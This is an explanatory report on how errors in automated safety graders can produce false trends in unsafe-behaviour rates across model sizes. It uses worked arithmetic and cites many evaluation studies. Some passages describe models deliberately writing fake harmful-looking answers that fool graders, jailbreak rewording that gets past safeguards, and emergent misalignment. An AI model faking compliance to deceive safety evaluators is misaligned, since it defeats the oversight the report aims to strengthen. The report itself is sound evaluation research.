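# Validating automated safety graders so that their errors do not create false trends across model sizes

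## What a safety grader does and how its mistakes are counted

A safety grader is software that reads a language model's output and labels whether it shows a particular unsafe behaviour. Some graders are classifiers trained for the job, and others are general language models following written instructions. Researchers use them because human review is slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), links their spread to the growing volume of evaluations. Many of those evaluations compare models of different sizes, usually measured by the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. If a grader's error rate differs between small and large models, the comparison can show a rise or fall in unsafe behaviour that did not happen.

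### A typical study

Researchers give the same prompts to models of several sizes and run a grader over every output. For each model, they plot the measured rate, which is the share of outputs the grader flags, against model size. The true rate is the share of outputs that show the behaviour the grader is meant to detect. Researchers don't observe the true rate directly, because that would require a reliable human judgement on every output.

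Studies of this kind mostly grade four behaviours. Harmful compliance is helping with a request that the model should decline. Refusal counts as a fault when the request was harmless. Deception is asserting something that conflicts with what the model otherwise treats as true. Misaligned answers express hostile or power-seeking aims that the prompt did not call for. A "positive" is an output that shows the behaviour being graded.

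Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both refusal and harmful compliance in over 7.1 million outputs from 21 models with public weights. Two graders classified each output as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Refusal and harmful compliance both varied less across the sizes and generations of a model family than between families.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for deception by putting each model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then asking it about the same fact in neutral terms. A grader identified which version of the fact each answer asserted, and a program compared the two. Across 27 models, honesty fell as training compute, a common stand-in for size, rose (rank correlation −0.60).

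*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) examined misaligned answers in models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters after further training on insecure code. Each model completed each of 240 sentence openings three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. The score gap between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code widened with model size (r = 0.67). This outcome is an average score rather than the share of answers flagged, but it depends on the grader in the same way.

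### Kinds of grader

Early studies often graded outputs without using a model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that they searched each output for stock refusal phrases and counted it as compliance if they found none. This method is repeatable and takes little compute, but an output can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, takes a description of a harmful behaviour together with an output and returns yes or no.

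A prompted model gets instructions but no extra training. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the grader is DeepSeek-V3.2, which must answer SAFE or HARMFUL. Its instructions are to answer HARMFUL only if the output contains concrete steps, code or other usable information that materially helps with the request, and to ignore the intent behind the request. Other prompted graders break the judgement into parts. StrongREJECT first checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the output is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the output on each. Both produce a number between 0 and 1, so the researcher must choose a threshold above which an output counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

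A panel has several models label each output and usually takes the majority label, which cancels individual mistakes only if the models do not share them. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models pick the better of two answers in 4,000 cases where a human had already voted. The ranking of nine systems based on the panel's majority votes correlated with the human ranking at 0.78, while the rankings from the two best single models each reached 0.89. The models judged preference rather than safety, so the result is only a warning about panels of safety graders.

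The choice of grader can change a result by a large factor. Al Hasan and Biswas report a harmful-compliance rate of 0.11% for Llama-3.1-8B under one of their graders and 1.12% under the other. Graders also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, graders based on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable outputs, while the ChatGPT-based one did the reverse. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's labels as true or adjust them with rules of thumb.

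### The two-by-two table

Evaluators count a grader's mistakes by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are human judgements of the same outputs, preferably made without seeing the grader's labels. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, one author labelled 624 outputs this way, 366 as harmful and 258 as safe. A sample of outputs with both kinds of label is called an audit set. Humans also make mistakes, but the usual definitions treat the human label as correct.

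Suppose one model has produced 10,000 outputs, and humans have labelled them all and found 500 unsafe. No real study could afford this much labelling at scale. The grader flags 400 of the 500 unsafe outputs, along with 190 safe ones.

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 400 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 590 |
| Grader passes | 100 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,410 |
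| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The true rate is 500 in 10,000, or 5.0%, and the measured rate is 590 in 10,000, or 5.9%. All the usual error measures are calculated from the same four cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of truly unsafe outputs that the grader flags | 400 / 500 | 0.80 |
| False-negative rate | Share of truly unsafe outputs that the grader passes | 100 / 500 | 0.20 |
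| Specificity | Share of truly safe outputs that the grader passes | 9,310 / 9,500 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate | Share of truly safe outputs that the grader flags | 190 / 9,500 | 0.02 |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.98 − 1 | 0.78 |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe | 400 / 590 | 0.68 |

Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall". Youden's J also equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is easier to interpret. The grader flags 80% of unsafe outputs and 2% of safe ones, so its J is 0.78. A grader that flagged 30% of outputs at random would flag the same share of unsafe and safe outputs, so its J would be zero.

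Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor measure of a grader when the behaviour is rare. The grader in the table labels 9,710 of 10,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%. A grader that passed every output would have an accuracy of 95% and a J of zero.

The denominators of published error rates need checking. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compares a grader with human labels on 500 outputs. The grader passed 3 of the 186 outputs that humans labeled unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 they labeled safe. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%, but the correct rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. The difference matters little here because both rates are small. Dividing by 500 would distort the false-positive rate more, giving 8.6% (43/500) instead of 13.7% (43/314).

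Which outcome counts as "positive" also needs checking. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity and specificity with a correct answer as the positive. Where "correct" stands for "safe", the two terms are swapped relative to the table above.

### Why precision depends on how common the behaviour is

Sensitivity looks only at unsafe outputs and specificity only at safe ones, so neither changes merely because a model produces more or fewer unsafe outputs. Precision mixes the two groups:

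precision = (sensitivity × true rate) / (sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The same grader, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98, has much lower precision when unsafe outputs are rare. In 10,000 outputs from a model whose true unsafe rate is 1%, it catches 80 of the 100 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so its precision is 29%. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity, but it catches 1,600 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 160 safe ones, so its precision is 91%. A difference in precision between a small and a large model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the grader treats them differently.

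A grader can have high accuracy but modest precision for the same reason. Mu tested one prompted grader on 330 outputs, 73 of them truly positive, and found 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision, meaning that about a third of its flags were wrong. The published percentages are consistent with 55 positives caught, 18 missed, 30 negatives wrongly flagged and 227 passed. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee high precision either. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work, the grader caught 175 of 177 unsafe outputs but also flagged 112 safe ones, for a precision of 61%.

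Researchers are tempted to rely on precision because it is the easiest of these measures to estimate. They need human labels only for the outputs that the grader flagged, the top row of the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on outputs from four models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, all of which a fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader had already flagged. Humans judged 1,437 of them harmful, so the grader's precision on this sample was only about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, and the paper also reports that most of the sample lay at the harmless end of the scale.) Humans did not label any outputs that the grader passed, the bottom row of the table. We therefore cannot estimate how many unsafe outputs it missed, or calculate its sensitivity or J.

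### Three questions that validation can address

"We validated the grader" can mean that its individual labels are correct, that the rate it measures for one model is correct, or that the difference it measures between models is correct. A grader can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The accuracy of individual labels matters most when each label has its own consequence, as in a filter that blocks outputs one at a time. Researchers check this accuracy by comparing labels output by output, and even small checks require care. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them inspected 50 outputs on which their two graders disagreed, and that the human label matched one grader on 47 and the other on 41. Those counts add up to 88, but if the graders gave different labels on all 50 outputs, each human label could match at most one grader, and the total could not exceed 50.

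A grader can measure one model's unsafe rate correctly even if many of its labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. If the grader in the table had wrongly flagged 100 safe outputs instead of 190, those errors would have balanced the 100 unsafe outputs it missed. It would have flagged 500 outputs and measured exactly 5.0%, with 200 labels wrong. Comparing a model with a safety threshold requires an accurate rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses one version of this problem, testing whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is above a set limit when most of the labels come from an imperfect grader.

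The rest of this report is about whether the measured change between models is correct. That change can be correct even if both rates are wrong. For example, if a grader adds 0.9 percentage points to the rates of both a small and a large model, the difference between them is still correct. Differential error, meaning grader error whose rates differ between the models being compared, can produce a false trend, which is a change in the measured rate that does not occur in the true rate.

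*Remembering More, Risking More* includes an audit that shows how grader errors can distort a comparison, though it compares outputs produced with and without memory rather than model sizes. One human annotator labelled 855 pairs of outputs, with one output from each condition in every pair. The grader's sensitivity was high in both conditions, at 0.99 with memory and 0.95 without, but it wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe outputs produced with memory and 4.5% of those produced without. Memory raised the unsafe share from 9.7% to 20.7% (11 points) by the human labels and from 13.3% to 33.6% (about 20 points) by the grader's labels, so the grader got the direction right but nearly doubled the size of the effect.

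An audit that pools outputs from every model can miss this. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) note in *JuStRank* that most earlier validation of graders used for ranking scored single responses without regard to which system wrote them, and so overlooked a grader's bias for or against particular systems. Conversely, in Han and Kim's data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual human votes (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it picked the same winner as the human votes on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems that those votes clearly separated.

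The size studies described earlier checked their graders, but the checks do not show whether grader error changes with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein compared their grader's scores on 100 completions with those of a second language model, which cannot reveal mistakes that both models make. Ren and colleagues compared their automated pipeline with human labels on 150 examples drawn from all their models and found 86.4% agreement. They evaluated 30 models, so an even split would give five examples per model, too few to tell whether the grader erred more often on large models than on small ones.

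## How grader mistakes become a trend

The outputs that a grader flags are a mixture of unsafe outputs it caught and safe outputs it flagged by mistake. The measured rate adds the two together, each as a share of all outputs:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

For the grader in the two-by-two table, this gives 0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9%, as the table shows. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a shorter version:

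measured rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate

On a chart of measured rate against true rate, this is a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate and has slope J. Under this grader, a model that never misbehaves has a measured rate of 2%, and a model that always misbehaves has a measured rate of 80%. The measured rate is correct only when the true rate is 9.1%. It is too high below that point and too low above it. Lee and colleagues plot the same relationship for a grader of correct answers with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The measured and true rates match there at 75%, so a safety grader with those error rates would overstate the rate of any behaviour that occurs less than 75% of the time.

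### Equal error on both models

Suppose the grader has the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate on a small model and a large one. Subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the false-positive rate and leaves:

measured difference = J × true difference

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Balanced Accuracy* and describe the grader as a "linear filter". With J at 0.78, a true rise from 5% to 10% becomes a measured rise from 5.9% to 9.8%, or 3.9 points instead of 5. Because J cannot exceed 1, error rates that are the same for every model never enlarge a difference, and they cannot reverse one while J is positive. When J is zero, every model gets the same measured rate regardless of its true rate. A negative J, which means the grader flags safe outputs at a higher rate than unsafe ones, reverses the trend.

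A smaller difference is harder to distinguish from sampling noise, so Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the grader with the highest J. In their example of 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of them violations, one grader has 85% accuracy and a J of 0.61, and another has 90% accuracy and a J of 0.49. A true 10-point difference would shrink to 6.1 points with the first grader and to 4.9 with the second, even though the second is more accurate. In their simulations of 100,000 comparisons, choosing by J (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) picked the grader that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for choosing by accuracy. However, each simulated grader had the same two error rates for every model it scored, so the simulations did not test differential error.

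### A flat true rate and unequal error

Now suppose that the true rate is the same for both models and the grader's error rates are not. Subtracting the measured rates gives:

false difference = true rate × change in sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × change in false-positive rate

The rest of this report uses an example with two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Both have a true rate of 5%. The grader's sensitivity is 80% on both. Its false-positive rate is 2% on the small model and 8% on the large one, perhaps because the large model writes longer answers.

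| Per 10,000 outputs | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Safe but flagged | 190 | 760 |
| All flagged | 590 | 1,160 |
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Measured rate | 5.9% | 11.6% |

The measured rate nearly doubles, and 570 extra false positives account for the whole rise. This matches the formula, which gives 0.95 × 6 points = 5.7 points.

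Neither model's figures look alarming on their own, since J is 0.78 on the small model and 0.72 on the large one. A significance test would not reveal the problem either. With 10,000 outputs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the measured rise is 4.9 to 6.5 points, although the true rise is zero. Grading more outputs would narrow the interval around 5.7.

When the behaviour is rare, false positives are the main source of false trends. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point change in the false-positive rate moves the measured rate 19 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. Raising the grader's sensitivity on the large model from 80% to 100% would add only one point to the measured rate. Sensitivity matters more than the false-positive rate when most outputs show the behaviour.

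In practice the true rate and the error rates may all change together. The measured difference then has three parts:

measured difference = J on the small model × true difference + large model's true rate × change in sensitivity + (1 − large model's true rate) × change in false-positive rate

The audit in *Remembering More, Risking More* provides every number needed for this calculation, with the no-memory condition in place of the small model. Its grader measured a 20-point rise. About 10 of those points are the true 11-point rise multiplied by J, 9.5 come from the grader's higher false-positive rate with memory, and 0.8 come from its higher sensitivity.

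Differential error can also hide an improvement. If the 70B model's true rate were 1% instead of 5%, its measured rate would be 8.7%. The study would report a rise from 5.9% to 8.7% even though the true rate had fallen from 5% to 1%.

### What equal error does to rare behaviour

A grader with the same error rates at every model size preserves the direction of a trend but can badly distort its proportions. Suppose the true rate roughly triples with each step up in model size, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

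| Model | True rate | Measured rate | Measured rate relative to previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.1% | 2.1% | – |
| Second | 0.3% | 2.2% | × 1.1 |
| Third | 1% | 2.8% | × 1.2 |
| Fourth | 3% | 4.3% | × 1.6 |
| Largest | 10% | 9.8% | × 2.3 |

From the smallest model to the third, the true rate grows tenfold, but the measured rate rises only from 2.1% to 2.8%. A reader would probably conclude that little changes until the fourth model, when the behaviour suddenly appears. The distortion is clearest on a logarithmic scale, where the true rates lie close to a straight line but the measured rates stay nearly flat before rising. On an ordinary scale, the measured curve keeps the shape of the true one but is scaled down by J and shifted up by the false positives.

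False positives also make the early growth hard to detect. Out of 1,000 outputs per model, a perfect grader would flag about 1 from the smallest model and 10 from the third. This grader would flag about 21 and 28, and each of those counts typically varies by about five by chance.

### The argument that errors cancel

Using the same grader for every model justifies an unaudited comparison only if the grader's errors cancel. That requires the grader to have stayed the same, an unchanged grader to have equal error rates on every model, and equal error rates to leave the comparison undistorted.

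By the equations above, equal error rates multiply differences between true rates by J, which shrinks them, and also distort the ratios. The errors would cancel exactly only if every measured rate were wrong by the same number of points, but the size of the error depends on the true rate. This grader adds 0.9 points at a true rate of 5% and subtracts 0.2 at 10%. When an imperfect grader has equal error rates across models, its errors therefore cancel exactly only if the true rates are also equal, in which case there is no trend to measure.

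Whether error rates are equal across models is an empirical question. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) make the best-supported case that grader errors cancel out in safety scoring. They used graders of several sizes to score models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, in normal and deliberately unsafe versions. Scores varied more with the model being scored than with the grader (partial η², a measure of explained variance, was 0.52 against 0.25). The two larger local graders mostly disagreed with a GPT-5 grader by only one step on a five-step severity scale. From this they argue that graders differ mainly in overall strictness, and that this difference has less effect when researchers compare two models under the same grader.

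The argument is reasonable for strictness, and Gautam and colleagues do not claim that the grader's influence vanishes. But the statistical model behind the variance figures adds separate effects for the scored model, the grader and the model that conducts the conversation. It has no term for differential error, where a grader is stricter with some models than with others, so that interaction is counted as unexplained variance.

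Other studies did test whether graders favour models from their own family. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which covers the psychological safety of chatbots, says that "a uniform shift cancels in comparisons" but reports a shift that was not uniform. A Gemini grader gave Gemini's own outputs an average score of 4.14, while two other graders gave the same outputs 3.16. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, graders were also more lenient towards models from their own family, but the effect was modest and did not substantially change how the models compared. If every model in a size series comes from one family, constant leniency towards that family may largely cancel out, but leniency that grows with model size would not.

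*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested cancellation directly. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same multiple-choice exam questions, which had known answers. Two graders then read the models' reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct choice. A "positive" here is a correct answer, so the study measures accuracy rather than safety, but the equation is the same. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

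| Subject | True difference | Measured by Mistral Large | Measured by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

Five of the eight measured differences have the wrong sign. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because most answers were correct, this gap in sensitivity greatly affected the scores, and Gemma scored well below Qwen despite being the better model.

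Two of the measured differences are almost exactly right, and Fiedler attributes both to luck. In law, Mistral Large overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points, so the two errors cancelled. The other grader got the direction of the difference wrong on the same answers. A plausible difference is therefore poor evidence that a grader's errors have cancelled. The two models are similar in size and come from different families, so the results don't show how often cancellation fails within a size series. They show only that using one grader on one set of questions does not guarantee cancellation.

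### Error rates in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) relies on grader errors partly cancelling out. It tested eight models with public weights on hazardous requests, first in plain form and then reworded to get past the models' safeguards. A panel of automated graders labelled the responses. Checked against human labels, the panel judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. Maple and colleagues conclude that the unsafe rates are not precise estimates, but that the panel was stable enough for relative grading, which compares each model with a fixed reference model.

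Those error rates imply a J of 0.457. If they applied equally to every model, a doubling of the true rate from 5% to 10% would raise the measured rate by 2.3 points, from 40.2% to 42.5%. If the true rate were 5% for two models but their false-positive rates differed by three points, their measured rates would differ by 2.85 points, more than the doubling would produce.

Relative grading divides each model's measured rate by the reference model's, which makes the problem worse in one respect. Division cancels an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor, but it doesn't cancel false positives, because they add to the rate. If the reference model's true rate is 5% and another model's is 30%, the true ratio is 6, which would get the benchmark's lowest grade, "Poor". At the published error rates, the measured ratio would be about 1.3, which would get "Good", the same grade as a model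 with a true rate of zero.

The published figures also show that the panel's error rates differed between sets of responses, even with the same settings. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a higher share of unsafe ones, must flag at least 37.9% of all responses. The benchmark's overall measured unsafe rates were 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% on reworded ones. Unless the 37.9% has a different denominator from the one described, the panel's false-positive rate on the benchmark's own responses must have been far lower than on the 859 human-labelled responses used to check it, which came from a different mix of models and prompts.

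Maple and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors may vary between models and conditions and "may not cancel uniformly", and that relative grading does not remove errors related to a response's length and format. Such errors could affect their tentative finding about model size. Rewording requests raised the measured unsafe rate by about 21 points on average for the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, but three of the five larger models had lower measured rates on the reworded requests. Their possible explanations for these decreases include grader failure, real robustness, and models not understanding the reworded requests. Error rates pooled over all models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

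### Replacing the grader partway through a series

The remaining assumption, that the grader stayed the same, can fail when a series grows over months or years. If researchers score the earlier models with one grader and the later models with its successor, the two sets of scores have different error rates because they come from different graders.

Switching to a better grader causes the same problem. Suppose the true rate is 5% for every model, and the old grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The new grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so J rises from 0.78 to 0.90. The measured rate jumps from 5.9% to 9.5% when the grader changes. If the larger models are also the newer ones, as they often are, the jump looks like an effect of size.

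Switching graders partway through a series can cause a large jump in the results. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a model's rate of appropriate responses varied by up to about 20 percentage points depending on which of four graders was used. The graders in *aipsy-judge* differed even more in relative terms. Claude flagged failures in 30.8% of conversation turns that involved a crisis, and Gemini in 9.7%. A series that switched from Claude to Gemini halfway through could show failures falling by two-thirds even if the models' behavior stayed the same.

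*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines upgrades of this kind on four datasets, using Qwen3 graders of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Moving from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion Qwen3 grader clearly raised accuracy on two of the datasets, in one case from 46% to 62%. No other step between neighbouring graders, including those between MiniMax releases, gave a statistically reliable gain. The datasets mostly record which of two answers people preferred, so they do not provide error rates for safety labels.

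Even if two graders were equally accurate, they could measure different unsafe rates. The grader in the two-by-two table makes 290 mistakes in 10,000 outputs and measures a rate of 5.9%. Another grader that made 290 mistakes, all of them missed unsafe outputs, would measure 2.1% on the same outputs.

A newer version of a grader can be more lenient than the old one, so researchers cannot assume it is stricter and adjust for that. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three graders score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma version looked stricter on constructed test proposals, but its shift on the main pool was small enough to be chance. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the main pool the same score, so any threshold would put at least 93% of those proposals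 on the same side, and the grader would not be useful there. On code reviews, the same Mistral version's scores still separated good work from bad, so a check on one task does not carry over to another.

Using the same grader also means keeping its model, instructions, scoring threshold and the software that reads its replies the same, because all of these affect the labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) excluded 4.6% of judgments because the software could not parse them. If the grader's replies are unreadable more often for one model's outputs, excluding them can shift that model's measured rate.

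The MLCommons benchmark changed its graders between versions 0.5 and 1.0. Rewording raised the measured unsafe rate by 19.8 points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models and prompts changed along with the graders.

When the old outputs still exist, the simplest remedy is to rescore the whole series with the new grader. If that costs too much, researchers can have both graders score a fixed sample before the switch. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 grader calls on such a sample. In their tests, this was enough to distinguish a uniform shift in scores from a changed ranking or a collapse onto one score. Even after the whole series is rescored, the new grader may still err more often on the large models than on the small ones.

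## Why a grader errs differently on small and large models

A grader normally sees a request and an output, but not the size of the model that produced the output. If its error rates differ between small and large models, the outputs must differ. A property of the outputs, such as their length or coherence, can produce a false trend if it changes with model size and affects how often the grader is wrong. Researchers have measured how several properties affect graders, but have rarely checked whether the same properties change with model size.

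In the table, "conjectured" means that the link is plausible but has no direct measurement behind it.

| Property of the output | Error it would mainly raise | Effect on graders | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or off-topic text | False positives | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Partial compliance | False negatives | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Fluent, hedged refusals | False positives | Conjectured | Conjectured |
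| Harmful-sounding but empty answers | False positives | Measured | Partly measured |
| Content the grader cannot assess | False negatives or missing labels | Measured for one grader | Conjectured |
| Narrative style | False negatives | Measured | Conjectured |
| Similarity to the grader's own style | False negatives | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Length | False positives | Measured for streaming detectors | Conjectured |

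### Incoherent and off-topic answers

Small models probably produce more repetitive, incoherent or off-topic text. A grader checking whether such text endorses harm may flag it simply because nothing in it resembles a refusal. These false positives would raise the measured rate of harmful endorsements for the smallest models, which could hide a real increase with size or create a false decrease.

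Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Studies of it commonly include a safeguard against counting incoherent answers as misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Nadaf argues that without this minimum coherence score, the measured misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell.

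The floor can also mislead. Nadaf pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers by changing its internal activations, in steps of increasing strength. At a setting that kept the text fluent, 98.1% of answers were coherent and 45.4% counted as misaligned. One step further, only 4.7% were coherent and the misaligned rate fell to 5.4%, which looks like a recovery. Yet 87.4% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. (An answer must be coherent to count as misaligned, so the 5.4% and the 4.7% cannot be shares of the same set of answers.)

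A milder version of this could occur across model sizes. Suppose 10% of coherent answers are misaligned at every size, but 70% of the small model's answers pass the coherence floor and 99% of the large model's do. Misalignment then rises from 7.0% to 9.9% as a share of all answers but stays at 10% as a share of coherent answers. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so a size study should report each model's share of coherent answers along with its misaligned rate. It is untested whether the floor excludes more answers from small models. Nadaf used one model size, and every answer from the fine-tuned versions in the main experiment passed.

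Other exclusions can change a comparison too. Nadaf also removed answers on the same subject as the training data, because bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice is not a sign of broad misalignment. This exclusion removed about a third of the answers that had counted as misaligned and widened the gap between two versions of the model from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

The alignment threshold has a similar effect when scores bunch around it. In one set of 2,100 answers, Nadaf's grader used only ten different alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20, which counts as misaligned, or 30, which does not. If a grader were even slightly more lenient towards fluent text, many of a large model's answers could move from 20 to 30, and the model's measured misalignment rate would drop sharply.

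### Partial compliance and hedged refusals

Plain refusals are easy to grade. In *CAREBench*, a system that gave the same one-sentence refusal to every prompt passed 99.9% of the time. Answers that both refuse and help are harder to grade. *CAREBench* calls an answer an "unsafe redirect" if it declines the stated request but then gives help that advances it. A grader that gives too much weight to the opening refusal will pass this answer, which is a false negative. A grader that treats any engagement as compliance will produce false positives by flagging answers that decline and then offer something harmless.

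The difference can be small on the grader's scale. Two CAREBench answers began by correcting the same mistaken belief, but only one went on to give instructions. The panel scored them 1.0 and 2.0 out of 5, on either side of the 1.7 threshold the researchers had chosen to separate such cases. People also find the task difficult. When a second parent relabelled answers to 30 prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time.

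Unsafe redirects made up most of the failures the panel found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while failures from Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 were mostly usable scripts, code and similar material. A grader that often missed unsafe redirects would understate Gemini's failure rate the most. CAREBench doesn't compare sizes within a family or give a separate error rate for unsafe redirects, so it is a conjecture that this effect varies with model size.

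When a large model refuses a request, it may explain at length why the request is dangerous and repeat much of its vocabulary. A grader may mistake this for harmful content, producing a false positive. Graders that search for stock refusal phrases can also miss refusals that are worded differently. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same four words, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were more varied. The two models are about the same size, so refusal wording can vary for reasons other than size.

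Hedging can also make an unsafe answer look safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. The graders were choosing between answers, so this figure is not a false-negative rate for labels on single outputs.

### Harmful-sounding but empty answers

Some answers, such as a recipe for a chemical that does not exist, sound dangerous but would not work. Whether flagging one is a mistake depends on the study's definition of harm. If harm means usable help, the flag is a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead had annotators label an answer harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. Researchers need to choose a definition before they count errors.

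*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models with instructions to write answers that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed. Eight graders scored the answers that were not refusals. The scores rose with the models' general capability, and even graders designed to separate willingness from accuracy failed to recognise the flawed answers. This is evidence that false positives can increase with capability, which usually increases with size.

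The conclusion holds only if the fakes are harmless. The paper acknowledges that current models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at falsifying them. If some of the fakes contained real information, flagging them was correct.

The false-positive rate will rise with model size even if large models write more convincing fakes but no more of them. Suppose 5% of each model's safe outputs are fakes, and the grader flags 40% of the small model's fakes and 90% of the large model's. Fakes then add 2.0 percentage points to the small model's false-positive rate and 4.5 to the large model's.

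In a separate experiment on how often models choose to fake, the researchers gave each model an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking. Across 41 models, the tendency to fake had no reliable relationship with capability (r = 0.21, p = 0.18). It rose with size and generation in the Gemini family, but Grok 3 mini and GLM 4.5 Air faked more than their larger counterparts. The resulting grader error could therefore rise with size in one family and fall in another. These figures don't show how often models fake in ordinary use, where nobody presents it as an option.

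Small models can produce empty answers through honest but failed attempts to help. Under a definition based on usable help, flagging these attempts would inflate small models' measured rates. The two sources of false positives could partly cancel, or produce a curve that is high at both ends.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* shows how much a grader's definition of harm can matter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged 92.5% of answers from an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, while a grader that looked for usable harmful detail flagged 27.5%. For a version trained to give natural, explained refusals, the figures were 35.6% and 20.8%. The share of flagged answers fell by about 57 points with Llama Guard and 7 with the other grader. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these labels with human ones, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from grader error rather than the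 different definitions.

### Content the grader cannot assess

Large models may write technical material that the grader lacks the knowledge to check. They may also be better at answering in a code or another unusual format. Maple and colleagues report that encoded, transformed and narrative answers are particularly hard for both graders and trained human annotators to judge.

Human mistakes on difficult material can look like grader errors. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 outputs on which the grader and the original human label disagreed, without seeing either label. They overturned the human label on 18 of them, so about a fifth of the apparent grader errors were human errors. They did not relabel outputs on which the grader and the human agreed, so any shared mistakes would have remained. If large models write more of the difficult material, human labels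 may also be less reliable for them.

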